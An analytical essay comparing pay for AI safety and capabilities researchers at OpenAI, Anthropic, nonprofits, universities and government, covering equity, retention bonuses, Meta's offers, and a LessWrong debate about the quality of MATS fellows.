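In OpenAI's two most recent advertisements for comparable jobs in San Francisco, the advertised pay is slightly higher for the safety job. On 18 November, the salary for *Researcher, Alignment* was $295,000 to $500,000. On 29 November, the salary for *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job on the team behind the reasoning models o1 and o3, was $295,000 to $445,000. The midpoints are $397,500 and $370,000, a ratio of 1.07.

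Most of OpenAI's other research jobs were also advertised at $295,000 to $445,000. In safety, this was the salary for *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a job designing attacks and tests to reveal how AI systems could go wrong, and for *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*. It was also the salary for a capabilities job, *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, which involves training models on artificial data and tasks. OpenAI's own page listed the same Synthetic RL salary in October. In August, the salary was also the same for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*. The RSI (recursive self-improvement) team builds AI systems to speed up OpenAI's research and eventually carry it out.

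In July, the job board Hotfix listed two more OpenAI jobs at this salary, one on preventing loss of control over advanced models and one on improving Codex, OpenAI's coding system.

Two capabilities jobs had different pay bands. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, which involves preparing models for ChatGPT and other products, paid up to $555,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Context* (2026), also a post-training job, had a lower band than any of the safety jobs.

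| OpenAI job, 2026 | Kind of research | Advertised | Salary band | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Safety | November | $295,000–$500,000 | $397,500 |
| Misalignment Research | Safety | April to July | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| Pretraining Safety | Safety | June and July | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| Loss of Control | Safety | July | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| RL/Reasoning | Capabilities | November | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
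| Synthetic RL | Capabilities | July to October | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| Recursive self-improvement | Capabilities | August | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| Codex | Capabilities | July | $295,000–$445,000 | $370,000 |
| Post-Training | Capabilities | June and July | $295,000–$555,000 | $425,000 |
| Context | Capabilities | May | $250,000–$380,000 | $315,000 |

The average midpoint of OpenAI's advertised salary bands is about $377,000 for the four safety jobs and $370,000 for the six capabilities jobs. These advertisements are further apart in time than Anthropic's pair from March, but this matters less because several of OpenAI's bands stayed the same for months. For example, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) listed the same salary on 29 April as in later copies.

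OpenAI's advertised salaries were therefore roughly equal for safety and capabilities researchers, except at the top of the range. The highest salary for post-training was $55,000 more than the highest for alignment and $110,000 more than the highest for the other safety jobs, so a very experienced researcher might still earn more by working on products.

Anthropic's midpoint salary for reinforcement learning was 82% higher than OpenAI's for RL/Reasoning, but its midpoint for alignment was only 7% higher. If good reinforcement learning researchers could get $675,000 in salary anywhere, OpenAI would struggle to hire them at $295,000 to $445,000 unless it made up the difference in shares and bonuses. Some of the gap between Anthropic's reinforcement learning and alignment salaries may therefore exist because it gives certain teams a larger share of their pay as salary, which would make its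 advertisements a poor guide to differences in total pay. OpenAI could likewise be giving different amounts of equity to teams with matching salaries.

### What salary bands leave out

OpenAI could still pay safety researchers less on average than capabilities researchers, because its standard band is $150,000 wide and it sets individual pay by location, knowledge, skills and experience. This uncertainty is much smaller for Anthropic's alignment and reinforcement learning jobs, whose pay bands barely overlap.

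Pay bands also combine people of different seniority. OpenAI advertised its misalignment job for a senior researcher with at least four years' experience in a relevant field, but set no minimum number of years for its Synthetic RL job. If the safety recruits are more experienced but the two groups earn the same on average, safety researchers earn less than capabilities researchers of equal seniority.

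The qualifications Anthropic listed give little support to the idea that differences in seniority explain its pay gap. The interpretability job, which started at $315,000, called for five to ten or more years of experience building software. The main reinforcement learning job, which started at $500,000, called for no specific number of years and did not require publications or academic research experience. Anthropic listed the same qualifications for that job in April as in January, when the salary was $280,000 to $425,000.

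Such lists are only a rough guide to whom a lab hires. Anthropic could have raised its standard in interviews without changing the advertisement, and it looked for research judgement or senior experience in its Universes recruits. But if it had wanted more senior people for reinforcement learning in general, it would probably have mentioned this when it nearly doubled the salary.

Equity is the biggest omission from advertised salaries. In 2024 Anthropic told alignment applicants that equity would be a major part of their pay, and that it would disclose the amount only when making an offer. OpenAI offers equity and, for eligible employees, performance bonuses on top of the advertised salary.

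Another difficulty is that many jobs mix safety with capabilities. OpenAI wanted its pretraining safety team to make base models both safer and more capable, and described the RL/Reasoning job as advancing alignment as well as capabilities. Anthropic described its main reinforcement learning job as improving both the capabilities and the safety of language models. But the listed projects, such as building faster training systems and new environments for AI agents, make it mainly a capabilities job.

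Moving the doubtful jobs from one group to the other changes the results very little. Most of OpenAI's mixed jobs have the standard pay band, so their grouping hardly matters. At Anthropic the most doubtful case is the reward model job. If it counts as safety, the average midpoint of the four safety jobs is 67% of the average for the four capabilities jobs, compared with 72% if it counts as capabilities.

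Finally, an advertisement does not show how many people a lab hires or what it pays existing staff. Anthropic's highest pay band might apply to five new reinforcement learning researchers or to a hundred. Existing staff could earn less than new recruits if the lab raised its offers without raising current salaries.

### How one pay scale could cover both groups

A lab could truthfully say that it pays safety and capabilities researchers on the same scale even if it advertises different pay bands for them. The scale might set a salary for each level of seniority, and the advertisements might cover different levels.

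In 2024, Anthropic told alignment applicants that their place in the salary band would depend partly on the company's "internal performance ladders". An applicant's place on a ladder depended on experience, education and performance in interviews or a work trial. Anthropic also said that it was committed to fair pay and had no boundary between engineering and research. Its alignment and reinforcement learning advertisements from 2026 both refer to internal job levels. The 2024 statements come close to describing a shared pay system, but neither they nor the 2026 advertisements show that one ladder covered both teams, or that the same level carried the same salary on each.

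An invented scale shows how the bands could differ if it did:

| Level | Salary on either team | Alignment job open to this level | Reinforcement learning job open to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $350,000 | Yes | No |
| 2 | $500,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $675,000 | No | Yes |
| 4 | $850,000 | No | Yes |

On this scale the lab would advertise alignment roles at $350,000 to $500,000 and reinforcement learning roles at $500,000 to $850,000, as Anthropic did. The midpoint for alignment would be 63% of the midpoint for reinforcement learning, even though any two researchers at the same level would have the same salary.

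This can explain Anthropic's bands only if the company wanted no alignment researchers above level 2 from its advertisement and no reinforcement learning researchers below level 2. The first is possible, since labs can recruit senior people through personal contacts. The second is harder to reconcile with the reinforcement learning advertisement, which did not require seniority.

A common scale can also hide unequal treatment in how the lab assigns levels. Suppose two candidates each have six years' experience and interview equally well, but the lab puts the alignment candidate at level 2 and the reinforcement learning candidate at level 3. The reinforcement learning candidate then earns $175,000 a year more, even though the lab pays everyone according to the scale. Or the lab might use the same levels for everyone and add a supplement for scarce skills. Its staff could then say that everyone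 is on the same scale, even though people at the same level earn different amounts.

Researchers who change teams would provide a better test of equal pay than any statement about a pay scale. If someone moved from reinforcement learning to alignment at Anthropic and kept the same salary and shares, that would be good evidence of equal pay for people already at the company. If the move meant a pay cut, pay would depend on the team as well as on seniority.

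### Why Anthropic might offer less for alignment

The simplest explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning makes Anthropic more money. The team's work has improved Claude's ability to write software and use computers, and customers pay for both. A better way to test whether a model is deceptive may be just as important to the company's mission, but it is harder to sell.

Anthropic may also find alignment researchers easier to hire. Through fellowships, it finds people who already want to work on safety and sees their research before hiring them. If many capable people would take an alignment job for $425,000, Anthropic has little reason to offer $675,000. If so, the lower salary partly results from the prestige of safety work, because people accept less money for a job they admire.

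OpenAI's advertised salaries are hard to reconcile with either explanation. They show no similar gap, even though reinforcement learning is also valuable to OpenAI and it can recruit from many of the same fellowships. The advertisements are consistent with two possible reasons. OpenAI might have to pay more to attract safety researchers because some of them distrust the company after it dissolved its superalignment team, or it might reward its most valuable capabilities researchers mainly through equity.

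Because of this gap, an applicant's choice of team can also be evidence of their motives. Someone who could have had either permanent job at Anthropic and chose alignment gave up about $250,000 a year in salary, based on the midpoints of the advertised ranges. That is some evidence of commitment, even though the alignment salary is very high by ordinary standards. Choosing alignment at OpenAI is much weaker evidence, because an applicant who cared only about salary would have little reason to avoid it.

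The evidence at Anthropic applies only to researchers who could have chosen either safety or capabilities work. An alignment researcher whom the reinforcement learning team would have rejected gave up nothing, and outsiders usually can't tell which researchers had both options.

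## Bonuses, exceptional offers and pay outside the labs

In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a one-time award for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of the full-time staff. The recipients were researchers and software engineers in areas including applied engineering, scaling and safety (Gülen, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, 2025). Altman said he was responding to movement in the market for AI talent.

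The amounts depended on role and seniority. Engineers would get hundreds of thousands of dollars on average, and the most sought-after researchers would get several million. NDTV, citing The Verge, gave the same range. OpenAI spread the payments over two years in quarterly instalments, and recipients could take cash, shares or both. Someone awarded $4 million would receive $500,000 a quarter, more than the $445,000 a year at the top of OpenAI's usual research salary band.

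OpenAI evidently thought that competitors might hire its safety staff, or that leaving them out of the award would cause resentment. But it did not publish the amounts by team, so the award is weak evidence of pay parity. Suppose ten safety researchers and ten scaling researchers each receive an award, usually $300,000. If one safety researcher and four scaling researchers get $4 million instead, the average is $670,000 in safety and $1.78 million in scaling. A gap like this is likely if OpenAI based the largest awards on what rivals would pay, because the rivals' best-known recruits that summer were people who trained models.

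### Shares on top of equal salaries

Even these awards are small compared with OpenAI's stock-based pay, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). A researcher who received that much in shares and a salary of $370,000, the midpoint of the usual band, would get a fifth of their pay as salary.

Even if safety and capabilities researchers earn equal salaries, shares this large could make their total pay differ by more than Anthropic's advertised salaries for alignment and reinforcement learning do.

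Stock also makes up most of what Anthropic spends on its staff. In the quarter covered by TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people, or $322,000 each, and nearly two-thirds of it was stock-based pay. The total overstates pay by including benefits and payroll taxes, but it also leaves out restricted stock units, which are shares that employees earn by staying for a set time. Anthropic will record the expense for those units only when it goes public, and that expense would have come to $2.9 billion by the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

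A researcher's joining date can affect their wealth more than their team does. Truenumbers' *Quanto guadagna uno sviluppatore Anthropic* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion at the end of May. Ignoring dilution from new shares, $500,000 of stock granted in February would have been worth about $1.4 million by June. Two researchers of the same rank, given grants of the same initial dollar value, could therefore end up with very different wealth because one joined three months earlier. If a lab's safety and capabilities teams grew at different times, a comparison of their average wealth would partly measure hiring dates.

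Official salary records don't settle the question either, because the job titles don't distinguish safety from capabilities and the figures exclude shares. In 2025, Anthropic declared 69 salaries to the US government for members of technical staff in San Francisco, ranging from $155,605 to $690,000, with an average of $315,000. OpenAI declared 78 for the same title, with an average of $325,000. Truenumbers also found a technical salary of $1.38 million in Anthropic's declarations for the first half of fiscal 2026. The highest advertised research bands at Anthropic stop at $850,000, so salaries can exceed the advertised bands even before shares.

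### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta made the largest offers of 2025. From June, reports described signing bonuses of $100 million for researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic whom Meta wanted for its new superintelligence lab (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Other accounts treat $100 million as the value of a whole pay package, which would be worth $25 million a year if paid over four years.

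By 1 July, Meta had hired seven researchers from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame, as Jackson reported in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* (2025). The lab's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on ChatGPT's first training pipeline, the main training methods for GPT-4 and OpenAI's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*. This is capabilities research, which Meta needed most because it had not yet released its own reasoning model.

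Meta also hired for safety. Summer Yue, a vice-president of research at the data company Scale AI who had spent six years at Google DeepMind, joined that July to work on alignment and safety (TBPN Digest, *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge*, 2025). In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, and other members of their team. Meta wanted to improve the security of its AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

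Meta does not seem to have disclosed what it paid any of these four, so it is unclear whether it made an exceptional offer for safety work. Yue's case is especially hard to interpret because she followed her former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta and might have gone for an ordinary executive's salary.

### Why Anthropic refused to match individual offers

Anthropic did not raise the pay of employees who had offers from Meta. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company assigns each recruit a level and "we don't negotiate that level, because we think it's unfair". He objected to paying one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Meta happened to pick that person. He also thought that a panicked response would damage Anthropic's culture, and that Meta was trying to buy commitment to its mission, which money could not buy.

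Burleigh cites figures showing that Anthropic kept 80% of employees hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Most of those two years came before Meta's offers, so the figures are little help in estimating how many people left because of them.

A rule against individual bargaining probably helps safety researchers because it keeps a lab from matching outside offers. If competitors make their biggest offers to people who train models, matching each offer will raise capabilities pay much faster than safety pay, even if the lab never decides to value one group more.

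But the rule doesn't stop a lab from raising pay for a whole team. Within eight months of Amodei's remarks, Anthropic was advertising much higher salaries for reinforcement learning roles than for alignment roles. Amodei had not said that a given level paid the same on every team, so Anthropic may have treated individuals consistently while letting the market set the pay gap between teams.

By August 2026, Amodei had reportedly begun to worry that recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money, and the engineer Gergely Orosz had pointed out that it reportedly paid more than any other AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price.

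### Why a few researchers earn over ten times their colleagues

The best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, according to rough estimates in *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI argues that the best researchers need not be ten times better than their colleagues to earn ten times as much. It applies the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of the "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and a larger number of less able people cannot replace that person.

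ChatGPT has almost a billion users, who all use the same few models. In a hypothetical example, a product earns $20 billion a year. A very good researcher would raise that by 1%, and a slightly better one by 1.1%. The difference is worth $20 million a year, so the company could pay the better researcher many millions more and still gain. At a company with revenue of $20 million, the same difference in ability would be worth only $20,000.

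The company would not pay so much if it could hire two very good researchers instead and get the same result. Epoch AI thinks it often can't, because labs have too little computing power to test every idea. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one from two. Adding very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

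Competition between labs increases the effect, since a lab that believes the winner of the race will earn trillions may pay almost anything to improve its chances. Epoch AI acknowledges other causes too, since some of the highest-paid people manage teams and some know the results of expensive experiments that a competitor would otherwise have to repeat. Without a good measure of research ability, nobody can say how much of the gap each cause explains.

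### Whether the same forces apply to safety research

A safety method can reach as many people as a new capability. If a researcher finds a better way to stop ChatGPT from helping with weapons, OpenAI can apply it to every conversation. But safety work often brings in little revenue, because customers will pay more for a model that writes better software, while preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits people who pay the lab nothing. The exceptions are methods that improve the product, such as training on human feedback, and safeguards that a lab needs in order to sell a model at all.

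The limit on computing power applies to some kinds of safety research. Someone who tests alignment methods on the largest models has to choose among expensive experiments, just as a capabilities researcher does, and good judgement is equally hard to replace. Other safety work is easier to divide among several people. Ten people looking for different weaknesses in a model will probably find more weaknesses than one exceptional person would. Much of fellows' work also needs only small models or public access to large ones.

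Secrecy also matters less in safety research than in capabilities research. Labs publish a lot of their safety research, so a competitor can often learn a method without hiring its inventor. A capabilities researcher who knows an unpublished training technique has more to offer a competitor.

Safety researchers are less likely than capabilities researchers to receive exceptional pay, even at a lab that otherwise pays the two groups equally. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers of each kind, all on $1.5 million a year except for three capabilities researchers on $30 million. The typical safety researcher earns as much as the typical capabilities researcher, but average pay is 57% higher for capabilities researchers. Whether this lab has parity depends on whether the three are more senior than everyone else or simply more valuable to a competitor.

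### Safety salaries at nonprofits

Nonprofits that do safety research used to pay far less than frontier labs. METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, advertised a research job in spring 2025 at $158,000 to $276,000. By March 2026 it was offering $250,000 to $450,000 for its main research job, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and was open to paying exceptional people much more. In August it offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a job running evaluations, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

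The rise was not steady, since METR had advertised for research engineers in 2024 at $180,000 to $420,000, though the 2025 job may have been for less experienced people. METR now says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs (METR's *Careers*), and the August range supports this. The midpoint of that range is 93% of the midpoint for Anthropic's alignment job and slightly higher than the midpoint of OpenAI's usual band.

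Redwood Research is a small nonprofit that studies the risk of misaligned AI and advises labs and governments. *Redwood Research*, its page on the job board of the charity 80,000 Hours, lists an empirical research job at $350,000 to $850,000, the same range that Anthropic advertised for pretraining work. Redwood's range for a people operations lead is $200,000 to $250,000.

Pay at other organisations varies widely. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, offers $250,000 to $500,000 for its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* job. The Alignment Research Center pays most people $150,000 to $400,000, according to its *Researcher (expression of interest)*. Resolution, an alignment research organisation in Berkeley and London, lists a salary for each level of seniority, unlike the labs' research advertisements. A senior engineer there gets $451,000 in person or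 $270,000 remotely, and the top level reaches $930,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*.

None of these advertisements mentions equity, and nonprofits have no shares to give. METR (2026) described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area "excluding equity". But a METR researcher at the August midpoint earns $394,500, while an OpenAI researcher with a middling salary and the average 2025 share award would earn $1.87 million, nearly five times as much.

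The shares are less certain than cash. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, after four months there, and lost all his shares because they only begin to vest after six. Staff who stay may also have to wait before they can transfer theirs. Anthropic's plan for going public lets certain employees transfer up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after its annual results, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. A cautious researcher might value $1.5 million in shares at half that, but the lab would still pay far more.

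### Universities and governments

University pay is much lower. University of California, Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists a salary of $124,200 to $156,000 for a one-year research post in spring 2026, with a possible extension. Even the highest salary is less than both what Redwood offers its people operations lead and the annual equivalent of an Anthropic fellow's stipend in 2026.

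The pay gap between universities and industry opened before the current boom. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. Earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while those of the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left academia permanently earned 63% more than similar people who moved between academic jobs, and published 65% fewer papers a year. These figures cover all AI research, so safety research may lose less than they suggest when labs let their safety teams publish.

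The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has to recruit in London, where OpenAI's employees receive an average of £2.3 million a year, according to LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026). Most of this is presumably in shares, which a government cannot offer. A salary of £150,000, very high for a British civil servant, would be about a fifteenth of that average.

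Few people in China can make a living from safety research. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work there has almost no funding, and a graduate who cares about AI risk is still expected to find a "real" job eventually. In San Francisco and London, high pay has made safety research a respectable career, which shows how much its standing depends on who is willing to fund it.

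### How parity inside the labs widens the gap outside

When a lab raises safety pay to match capabilities pay, it also widens the pay gap between its safety researchers and those who work elsewhere. The table uses Anthropic's advertised salaries to show by how much. It compares outside salaries with the midpoint of Anthropic's alignment band ($425,000), then with the midpoint of its main reinforcement learning band ($675,000), which would also be the alignment midpoint if Anthropic gave both teams the higher range.

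| Employer | Salary range | Midpoint | Share of alignment midpoint | Share if alignment matched reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 | 141% | 89% |
| Resolution (in person) | $236,000–$930,000 | $583,000 | 137% | 86% |
| METR | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,500 | 93% | 58% |
| Transluce | $250,000–$500,000 | $375,000 | 88% | 56% |
| Alignment Research Center | $150,000–$400,000 | $275,000 | 65% | 41% |
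| UC Berkeley | $124,200–$156,000 | $140,100 | 33% | 21% |

The midpoints are only a rough guide, because the wider ranges cover more levels of seniority. But METR would go from nearly matching Anthropic's alignment salary to paying little more than half of it, without changing its own pay. Equal shares would have a similar effect, and nonprofits could not offer them.

Nonprofits can respond by raising salaries, as METR and Redwood have, but the money has to come from donors or other funders instead of product sales. Redwood's midpoint salary would pay for four researchers at Berkeley's midpoint. Nonprofits that don't match the labs' pay may lose their best people to them, but matching it means the same funding pays for fewer researchers.

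Outside employers can offer some advantages at little cost. METR and the Alignment Research Center can sponsor skilled foreign workers without the annual visa cap that applies to companies. They can also offer independence from the companies whose models they study. This independence is a reason to want strong researchers outside the labs, but it also makes the pay gap awkward, because the companies whose frontier models METR and the UK institute test can offer the testers several times their current pay to join them.

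## The dispute over whom a prestigious field attracts

Selective fellowships and high salaries have helped bring many more applicants into AI safety, and people in the field disagree about whether these applicants are the right people. One of the fullest arguments took place in November 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers read. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS complained that researchers get more status and pay than people who start organisations, and that the field grows too slowly as a result. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, disagreed, and the two were soon arguing about whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse.

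### Habryka's case that prestige attracts the wrong people

Kidd admitted that he didn't really understand the worry that fast growth would fill the field with weaker people, since funders and programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high and turn weak applicants away. Habryka replied that many rejected applicants think the field owes them a place and become its adversaries, and that in the worst case they organise to weaken its judgement so that they can get in. The more people do this, the less an evaluator can learn from any application.

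He compared the problem to a market for lemons, in which sellers know which used cars are bad but buyers don't. Buyers will then pay only what an average car is worth, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, someone who has thought about AI risk for years gains little from having done so if they look the same on paper as someone who learned the right phrases in a weekend.

Habryka thought this had already happened at MATS. He said the typical participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. His argument, pieced together from several comments, runs roughly as follows:

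1. Machine learning jobs at the labs are among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world.
2. MATS is a route to those jobs, so people who want them apply whatever they think about AI risk.
3. MATS selects on things that such people can provide or imitate.
4. People who don't care about the danger, or don't understand it, do less to reduce it.
5. Therefore, as the jobs become more attractive, the typical fellow contributes less, even if fellows become better programmers.

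The salaries that labs advertise make the claim about jobs hard to dispute, and there is some evidence that people use fellowships to get those jobs. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, mentions reports of people applying to safety fellowships mainly because they expect a fast track into a lab, and describes a "huge premium" on having a mentor who works at one. These reports are second-hand and include no numbers, so they show that such applicants exist but not how common they are.

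MATS used to do more to deter people drawn by prestige or pay. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, explained that MATS deliberately paid much less than an industry internship, advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places that people worried about AI already read, and required background knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course. Some of these barriers have since weakened. Someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 remembered having to take a safety course before the first programme but not before the second, and by 2026 MATS was advertising to language researchers. The stipend is still modest by industry standards, but that deters few people who see three months in the fellowship as a route to a $400,000 job.

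### Why the falling acceptance rate settles little

Kidd pointed out that the MATS acceptance rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3% in three years. Habryka answered that he would expect this if more people were trying to game the process, and that a rising rate would have been evidence against his view. The fall is therefore evidence for his view, but very weak evidence, because the rate would also have fallen if MATS had become popular with the right people.

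Suppose a programme has 100 places and selects for technical skill, which is equally common among applicants committed to safety and those who only want a good job.

| | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Committed applicants | Committed fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 | 33% | 240 | 80 |
| Later, if prestige has mostly attracted careerists | 2,000 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Later, if concern about AI has spread | 2,000 | 5% | 1,600 | 80 |

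The acceptance rate is the same in both later cases, but one has four times as many committed fellows as the other. In both cases the panel also has many more good programmers to choose from than it did at first. Kidd could therefore be right that fellows' technical ability has risen, and Habryka could be right that their commitment has fallen.

### Kidd's answer

Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard with every cohort for four years, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. This answers only part of Habryka's worry. Applicants who learn to imitate what MATS wants put no pressure on it to lower its standard, and if they had fooled MATS, its staff would still think the standard was rising.

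Kidd's main argument was that most mentors want fellows who can carry out research, which usually means machine learning experiments. He thought fellows had steadily improved at this, judging by mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows got and their scores on the CodeSignal programming test. If a fellow's value lies mostly in doing research that experienced people think worthwhile, then fellows have become more valuable.

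Kidd rejected the claim that half of the fellows couldn't explain the danger. But he agreed that the average fellow spends much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. MATS had often tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people took part. Kidd considered the shift towards experiments an improvement, and he and Habryka disagreed more about that than about what had happened.

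Another participant in the wider debate defended Kidd's view by arguing that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can try, so the field lacks people to try them. This seems right for any one mentor's project but less convincing for the field as a whole, because somebody has to notice when the senior researchers' ideas are poor. A critic recalled that in winter 2023–24 between a third and a half of MATS projects were on interpretability. MATS later moved away from that area, and the critic thought the field would now be in a worse state if MATS had kept sending it strong engineers who lacked the understanding to judge how useful the work was.

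Kidd said that even the technical mentors whom Habryka rated highly seemed to choose fellows for research ability and to think that strategic judgement could come later. He also expected mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments. Habryka replied that large organisations need many more staff to carry out plans than to make them, so a programme that serves as their hiring pipeline will be under pressure to supply mostly the former. He agreed that people can often learn strategic judgement on the job, but was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the danger.

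### What the ratings can and cannot show

Kidd claimed that mentors' ratings had risen, but an analysis MATS produced six months later found them roughly flat. Kidd said at the time that he had no charts prepared, and he may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, which the analysis left out. Still, the ratings don't show steady improvement over the period when Habryka thought quality was falling fastest.

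The mentors' ratings don't support Habryka's claim either, because mentors mostly weren't measuring what he cares about. He suspected that MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted machine learning skill and had found people who suited them, and Kidd agreed that this was basically right. For example, every mentor might want strategic understanding one year and give an average rating of 7.3. Two years later, every mentor might want good engineering, get it, and also give an average of 7.3. The average would be the same even if strategic understanding had collapsed.

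MATS asked mentors to rate commitment to the mission separately, but mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. Motives are also hard to see in three months, because someone who wants a reference for a lab job has good reason to work hard and sound worried about AI. Their motives become clearer when they have to choose between two job offers and the less useful job pays more.

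The participant from the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts offers a more direct account, but it is only one person's. In 2025 they met some people who seemed never to have thought about AI as a threat to humanity, though they believed most were very concerned. People deeply preoccupied with the danger were also the exception in 2023. This suggests that Habryka's "half" was too high and that the early cohorts were less committed than he remembers. The participant guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer very impressive people in 2025 but also fewer very incompetent ones.

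If that is right, the average could hide a loss. Another commenter suggested, mostly from general reasoning, that early cohorts varied more and so produced more of the exceptional people who account for much of a field's progress. Suppose fellows' usefulness follows a bell curve with the same average in both periods, but the standard deviation falls from 1.5 points to 1. The share of fellows at least three points above average would drop from 2.3% to 0.13%, so a programme with 100 fellows would go from about two such people per cohort to about one every seven cohorts. The share of MATS fellows rated 8 or higher rose between summer 2024 and winter 2026, which is some evidence against this, though an 8 is a good mark, not an exceptional one.

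A decline in commitment might also have nothing to do with prestige. One commenter pointed out that the first cohorts could draw on everyone who had been interested in AI safety for years and was waiting for such a programme. Once those people had taken part, later cohorts had to consist mostly of newcomers, even if none of them wanted a lab job. The two explanations call for different responses, because teaching people why others worry about AI can help newcomers but may not make careerists care.

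MATS could test part of this with little effort. The participant in two cohorts proposed a closed-book test in which applicants explain, for example, why a system trained by reinforcement learning might come to seek power. Applicants would soon learn to pass it, but MATS could track understanding across cohorts by giving the test to departing fellows, when nothing depended on the result, and hiding names and dates from the graders. Motives would be harder to test, and nobody seems to have run recruitment experiments in AI safety like those researchers have run in other professions.

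### Whether a good researcher has to care about the danger

Habryka's argument also assumes that people who don't care about AI risk do less to reduce it. A MATS mentor who joined the exchange doubted this. For technical research, the mentor was more interested in people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern about AI risk was only sometimes a sign of that desire.

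In a related discussion, one commenter argued that someone indifferent to the danger could still build excellent tools for alignment researchers, out of curiosity or pride in good work. Another replied that such a person could satisfy those motives more easily by helping build more powerful AI. The reply is strongest for people at the start of their careers. An employer can direct an indifferent engineer's work while it employs them, but MATS has no say in what its fellows do after they leave, so what they want to do next matters a lot.

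### Careers reward quick and visible projects

The same mentor raised a problem that would exist even if every fellow were sincere. At a recent display of fellows' work, the mentor thought that a large majority had chosen fairly shallow investigations, and blamed this partly on incentives. A mentor may want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, but fellows' careers will benefit most from projects that outsiders can quickly recognise as achievements.

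The mentor, by contrast, had spent three months of a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. They produced only some blog posts, but believed the time had led them to think more deeply later. For their most recent MATS cohort, they looked for people who would be happy to do the same without feeling much pressure to produce something.

The argument assumes that employers reward what they can easily judge and that fellows need employers' approval soon after the programme. Anthropic wanted every fellow in its pilot to finish with a paper, which supports the first assumption, and the timing of most fellowships supports the second. But prestige may not be to blame for shallow projects, because three months is too short for most deep ones. MATS's extensions of 6 to 12 months should help, though fellows may need quick results to win one. A fairer test would compare the projects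 of fellows who already have a job waiting with those of fellows who don't. If those with jobs waiting take on harder questions, the pressure to impress employers probably makes projects shallower.

Stricter selection for motives, which Habryka favours, wouldn't solve this problem, and longer guaranteed funding would help more. Even a fellow who cares deeply about AI risk needs a job, and may reasonably decide to produce a quick paper now and do the difficult thinking later.

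### How much leakage into capabilities work matters

Some fellows end up making AI more capable. Kidd has said that MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Whether that ratio is good depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does.

In 2023 Kidd estimated that an extra MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 extra capabilities researchers. He argued that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly affected the danger, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy discoveries left. He later raised his estimate to about 100, though he said 10 was not a crazy figure.

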